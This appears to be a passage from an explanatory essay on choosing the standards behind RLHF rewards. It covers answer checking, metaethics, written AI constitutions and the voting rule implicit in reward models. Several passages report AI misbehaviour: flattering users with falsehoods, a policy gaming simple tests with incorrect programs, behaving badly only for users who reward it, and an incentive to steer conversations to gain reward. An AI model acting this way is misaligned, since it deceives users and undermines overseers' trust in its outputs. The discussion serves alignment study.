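A developer might want to overrule the 60 in every 100 users who prefer the flattering answer despite knowing the correct sum. To justify this, the developer might appeal to the truth, to standards that every assistant should meet whoever uses it, or to the wishes of everyone affected by such assistants.

### Checking answers instead of rating them

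When a question has a known answer, a rating is only evidence of what that answer is, and a rating that favours a wrong answer is bad evidence. The developer doesn't need to work out why the rater favoured it, and it is still wrong however many other raters agree with her.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers with a program instead of a human rater. Suppose the policy answers the price question eight times, and the program reads the final figure in each answer, giving 1 for "4% lower" and 0 for anything else. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so a right answer gets +0.25 and a wrong one gets −0.75. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Praise such as "Great instinct!" adds nothing to the score, so the policy can't learn raters' taste for praise from this reward.

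The program also misses some errors. It would give full marks to "4% lower, because shops always round down", even though the reason is wrong. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy likewise learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. Someone also has to write the answer key, which costs money and may introduce mistakes.

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, suggests extending this approach by asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. A person can check for a false statement, a contradiction or a missing heading without weighing up the rest of the answer. Cheng cites experiments in which models trained only by penalising wrong reasoning did as well at maths as models trained by standard methods. The paper has no new experiments, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard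 to handle this way.

Cheng also assumes that prohibitions never conflict, so each new one narrows the range of acceptable answers. But an answer that says almost nothing can avoid every listed error. Prohibitions can also conflict. If the rules are "don't endorse a wrong sum" and "don't discourage a learner", a policy that can only write a blunt answer or a flattering one will break one of the rules either way.

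A developer can combine correctness checks with ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.85 higher than the blunt one on the raters' reward, so a bonus of more than 0.85 for correctness would put the blunt one first. The developer could also discard wrong answers first and let raters rank the rest. The raters' liking for warmth would then affect only the choice between a blunt correction and a warm one, where it does no harm.

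This stops working when there is no answer key. If a user asks whether to lend her brother money, a program can check the interest but not the strength of her obligation to her family. If she asks whether her country should admit more refugees, it can check the statistics in an answer but not the conclusion. Rewarding only the checkable part may also make the rest of the answer worse, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded only the choice of answer and got unconvincing explanations.

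### Whether raters can all be wrong about value

Nobody has an answer key for how gently to correct a nervous learner. Whether there could be one is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about. Moral realists think some value judgements are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, all raters could be wrong about the worth of a comforting falsehood, just as they could all be wrong about a sum. Their shared preference would then be a bias even if no amount of reflection would change it.

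Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths. They think any standard has to come from people's attitudes, so a preference can be mistaken only when judged by other attitudes. These might be the attitudes the rater would have if she were better informed, or those of the people who will read the answers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers don't have to settle this dispute. In practice, they can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel therefore treats the problem as political, not metaphysical, and argues that developers should look for principles that people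 with different values would regard as fair.

The dispute still affects how much agreement can prove. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices that most people now condemn. A realist can easily explain the warning by saying that those societies were wrong and ours may be too. An anti-realist can say that those societies fell short of what their own members would have accepted on reflection, but then has to defend a particular account of reflection and face the difficulties of idealised preferences.

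Well-being is another possible standard. Gabriel notes that people disagree less about its main elements, such as health, education and friendship, than about most questions of value. An assistant that left a student believing the wrong answer to a sum would do worse by this standard, whatever the student preferred. But the standard doesn't settle how to trade one person's interests against another's, and stealing can be in someone's interest without being permissible.

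### What a good assistant would do

Raters may not be reporting their own wants, since developers often ask them which answer is more helpful or follows the instructions better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) interprets their replies as judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", meaning whether something is a good example of its type. A driving examiner who loves speed can still fail a candidate for speeding. On this view, ratings are evidence of a standard, and the standard is the proper target. It should fit the system's role, so a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to an ideal of good assistance.

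This gives developers another way to identify bias. A rater who favours some feature is biased if the role provides no reason to favour it. Confirming a wrong sum is bad tutoring, so raters who choose a tutor's flattering answer over a correction are biased, even if they would enjoy the flattery themselves. Flattery might be good in a birthday speech, where the role gives a reason for it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal assistant. It doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and may put her deeper values ahead of an immediate request. When she faces a hard choice, such as one between two careers, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It also respects other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

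This ideal favours correcting those of the 60 users who value learning maths. If a user knows the sum and only wants comfort, respecting her values could mean not correcting her. The ideal also has to specify how far a good assistant should defer to its user, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to decide collectively.

A role's existing standards can also be bad. Flattery, for example, was part of a courtier's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, so they want developers to adopt only norms that the people affected have negotiated, or could fairly agree to, and that the developers could justify to each of those people.

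### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel describes several ways to find such principles. One is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. A 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But Gabriel points out that these words meant different things in different codes. Companies wrote more of the codes than any other kind of organisation, and people in Africa and South America had little part in the process.

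Another method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Someone behind the veil wouldn't know whether she was a learner who might give up after a blunt correction or a shopkeeper about to set prices using an AI assistant's answer. She would probably want assistants to be kind without saying anything false. She would find it harder to decide what they should do when kindness and accuracy conflict, and people might disagree about that even behind the veil.

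Gabriel's remaining suggestion is public discussion and voting, which can make principles legitimate as well as reasonable, because people have endorsed them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles that come from a fair process of social deliberation.

One objection is that people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use the norms people would agree to if they bargained, which would also avoid endless negotiation. But someone would have to predict the bargain, which brings back much of the difficulty of idealised preferences. Their better reply is that when an assistant's answers hardly affect anyone but the user, people can use different assistants and lose little by disagreeing. Agreement matters most where one person's assistant can harm others, and minimal safety standards may be easier to agree on than a complete ranking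 of outcomes.

### Written constitutions and the people who apply them

Some companies now write their principles down. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the constitution at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it in training to produce synthetic data and to rank answers, as raters do in ordinary RLHF. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but relies mostly on general principles and the reasons for them.

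Under this approach, a rater's preference for flattery is an error if it goes against the document. The document also lets outsiders dispute the developer's choice, whereas a rater's reasons for choosing an answer usually go unrecorded. The document is also easier to revise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on preferences fixes the standard at the time raters make their choices, while users and the world keep changing.

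Writing a principle down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* likewise acknowledges that Claude's answers might not always match the constitution.

A deeper objection is that a constitution only moves the bias from raters to the people who write and interpret the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, and three more people and "several Claude models" as contributors. A few authors may be more careful than thousands of hurried raters, but they are less varied, and the public didn't choose them. Developers can ask the public to help write the principles, as the Collective Constitutional AI project did, but someone still has to apply the result. General principles rarely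 determine what to do in a particular case, as Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much principles leave to interpretation. It used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and two safety datasets of human comparisons between answers. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one, if either, each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs, the principles conflicted, with some favouring one answer and some the other. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all those that did favoured the same one.

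Where the principles agreed on an answer, raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their definition counts the principles as agreeing even if only one of the 21 supports an answer and the other 20 support neither. A rater might have had a good reason that wasn't on the list, or GPT-4o might have misapplied the principle.

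GPT-4o's own result illustrates the objection. When choosing between the answers, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, compared with about 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 16% for DeepSeek-V3 on Anthropic's data. GPT-4o did so well because its choices were being compared with its own interpretation of the principles. A developer who replaced raters with GPT-4o would get very consistent judgements, but they would be consistent with that interpretation.

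Buyl and colleagues also worked out which principles each judge favoured when principles conflicted. Reward models that they trained on the raters' choices ranked only 14–21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters, while two unrelated rankings would differ on about half. But on Anthropic's data, a version of Llama 3 differed from the raters on 69% of pairs before RLHF with such a reward model and 71% afterwards. They measured this by asking Llama which answer was better, so training may have changed what it wrote more than how it judged. Razeghi argues that many of these judgements show up only in the answers a model gives in use, so an audit of a fixed set of texts can miss them.

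### A voting rule hidden in the reward model

If no authority should decide for everyone, a developer could treat ratings as votes and try to count them fairly. Most developers already combine many raters' choices into one reward, usually without thinking of it as an election. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which voting rule this amounts to.

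Suppose the candidates are three answers about the price: the blunt correction (A), a warm correction (B) and the flattering falsehood (C). Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt correction | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: warm correction | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
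| C: flattering falsehood | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single fitted reward ranks answers by their average share of wins, which puts B first. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Here the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B ahead of A by about 0.31, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time.

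The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Real data rarely meet the second condition, and the choice of pairs can change the winner. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have led by 0.41. So which of the two corrections wins depends on whether the flattering answer is included in the comparisons, even though every rater ranks it below the warm one.

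Raters can exploit this too. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but campaigners who want to change how an assistant answers political questions might.

### Choosing a rule is a moral decision

B is a reasonable winner in this example because it is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% of raters like A least. Someone who believes in majority rule could just as reasonably choose A. The data can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same table. Gabriel points to results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, which show that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet every condition that seems reasonable. The Borda count fails one such condition here, since the order of A and B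 depends on C.

A third option is to choose the answer with the highest average benefit, which requires knowing how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, because it wastes their time, while the other 20% gain 20 units (the gains and losses are invented). Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 3.2 units (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but four in five users vote against it, so the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for mentioning it than for leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such choices, however many are collected, because the choices don't record how strongly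 anyone feels.

Giving more weight to strong feelings can be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful. Equal weights can also be unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example that if most raters fail to notice some form of discrimination, a system that counts everyone equally would miss it too. They suggest giving more weight to the people affected by the harm, partly because those people often know more about it. They also distinguish the rule for combining ratings from the goal it serves, so a developer who cares about overall welfare might still have good reason not to average everyone's votes.

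None of these rules removes a bias that all raters share, such as trust in a confident tone. Aggregation is useful for disagreements that remain once people have the facts, but not for questions that arithmetic can settle, such as what 20% of 120 is.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A reward model can give each answer a range of possible scores instead of reducing everyone's views to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that do this, with a wider range where the data contain conflicting judgements. They tested the models on Anthropic's comparisons, where raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One of the new models did so for 32.1% of them when the researchers used its average score. When they used a score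 near the bottom of the range, it did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

Using the bottom of the range is also a moral choice, because it gives whoever objects most a near-veto. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could also keep the assistant from ever telling a joke because a few raters hated them.

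Developers could also fit separate rewards for different people or groups, one of the options in the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues. In the example, the 60% would get blunt corrections and the 40% warm ones, so everyone would get their first choice. This is attractive for matters of style, but a model trained this way would also give false reassurance to the users who like it, much as the policy trained by Williams and colleagues behaved badly only with the few users who rewarded it for that.

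Rewards that change with the setting have a related problem. Suppose an assistant earns 0.6 per answer on average as a maths tutor and 0.9 as a companion. If it learns to maximise its total reward over a long conversation, it gains by steering the student from percentages to chat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate the context. A system that optimises each answer separately doesn't have this incentive, so developers can avoid it by using such rewards only for narrow tasks. They could also set one standard of accuracy for everyone and let users choose only the tone, so that the 60 users would get as much encouragement as they liked without being given the wrong sum.
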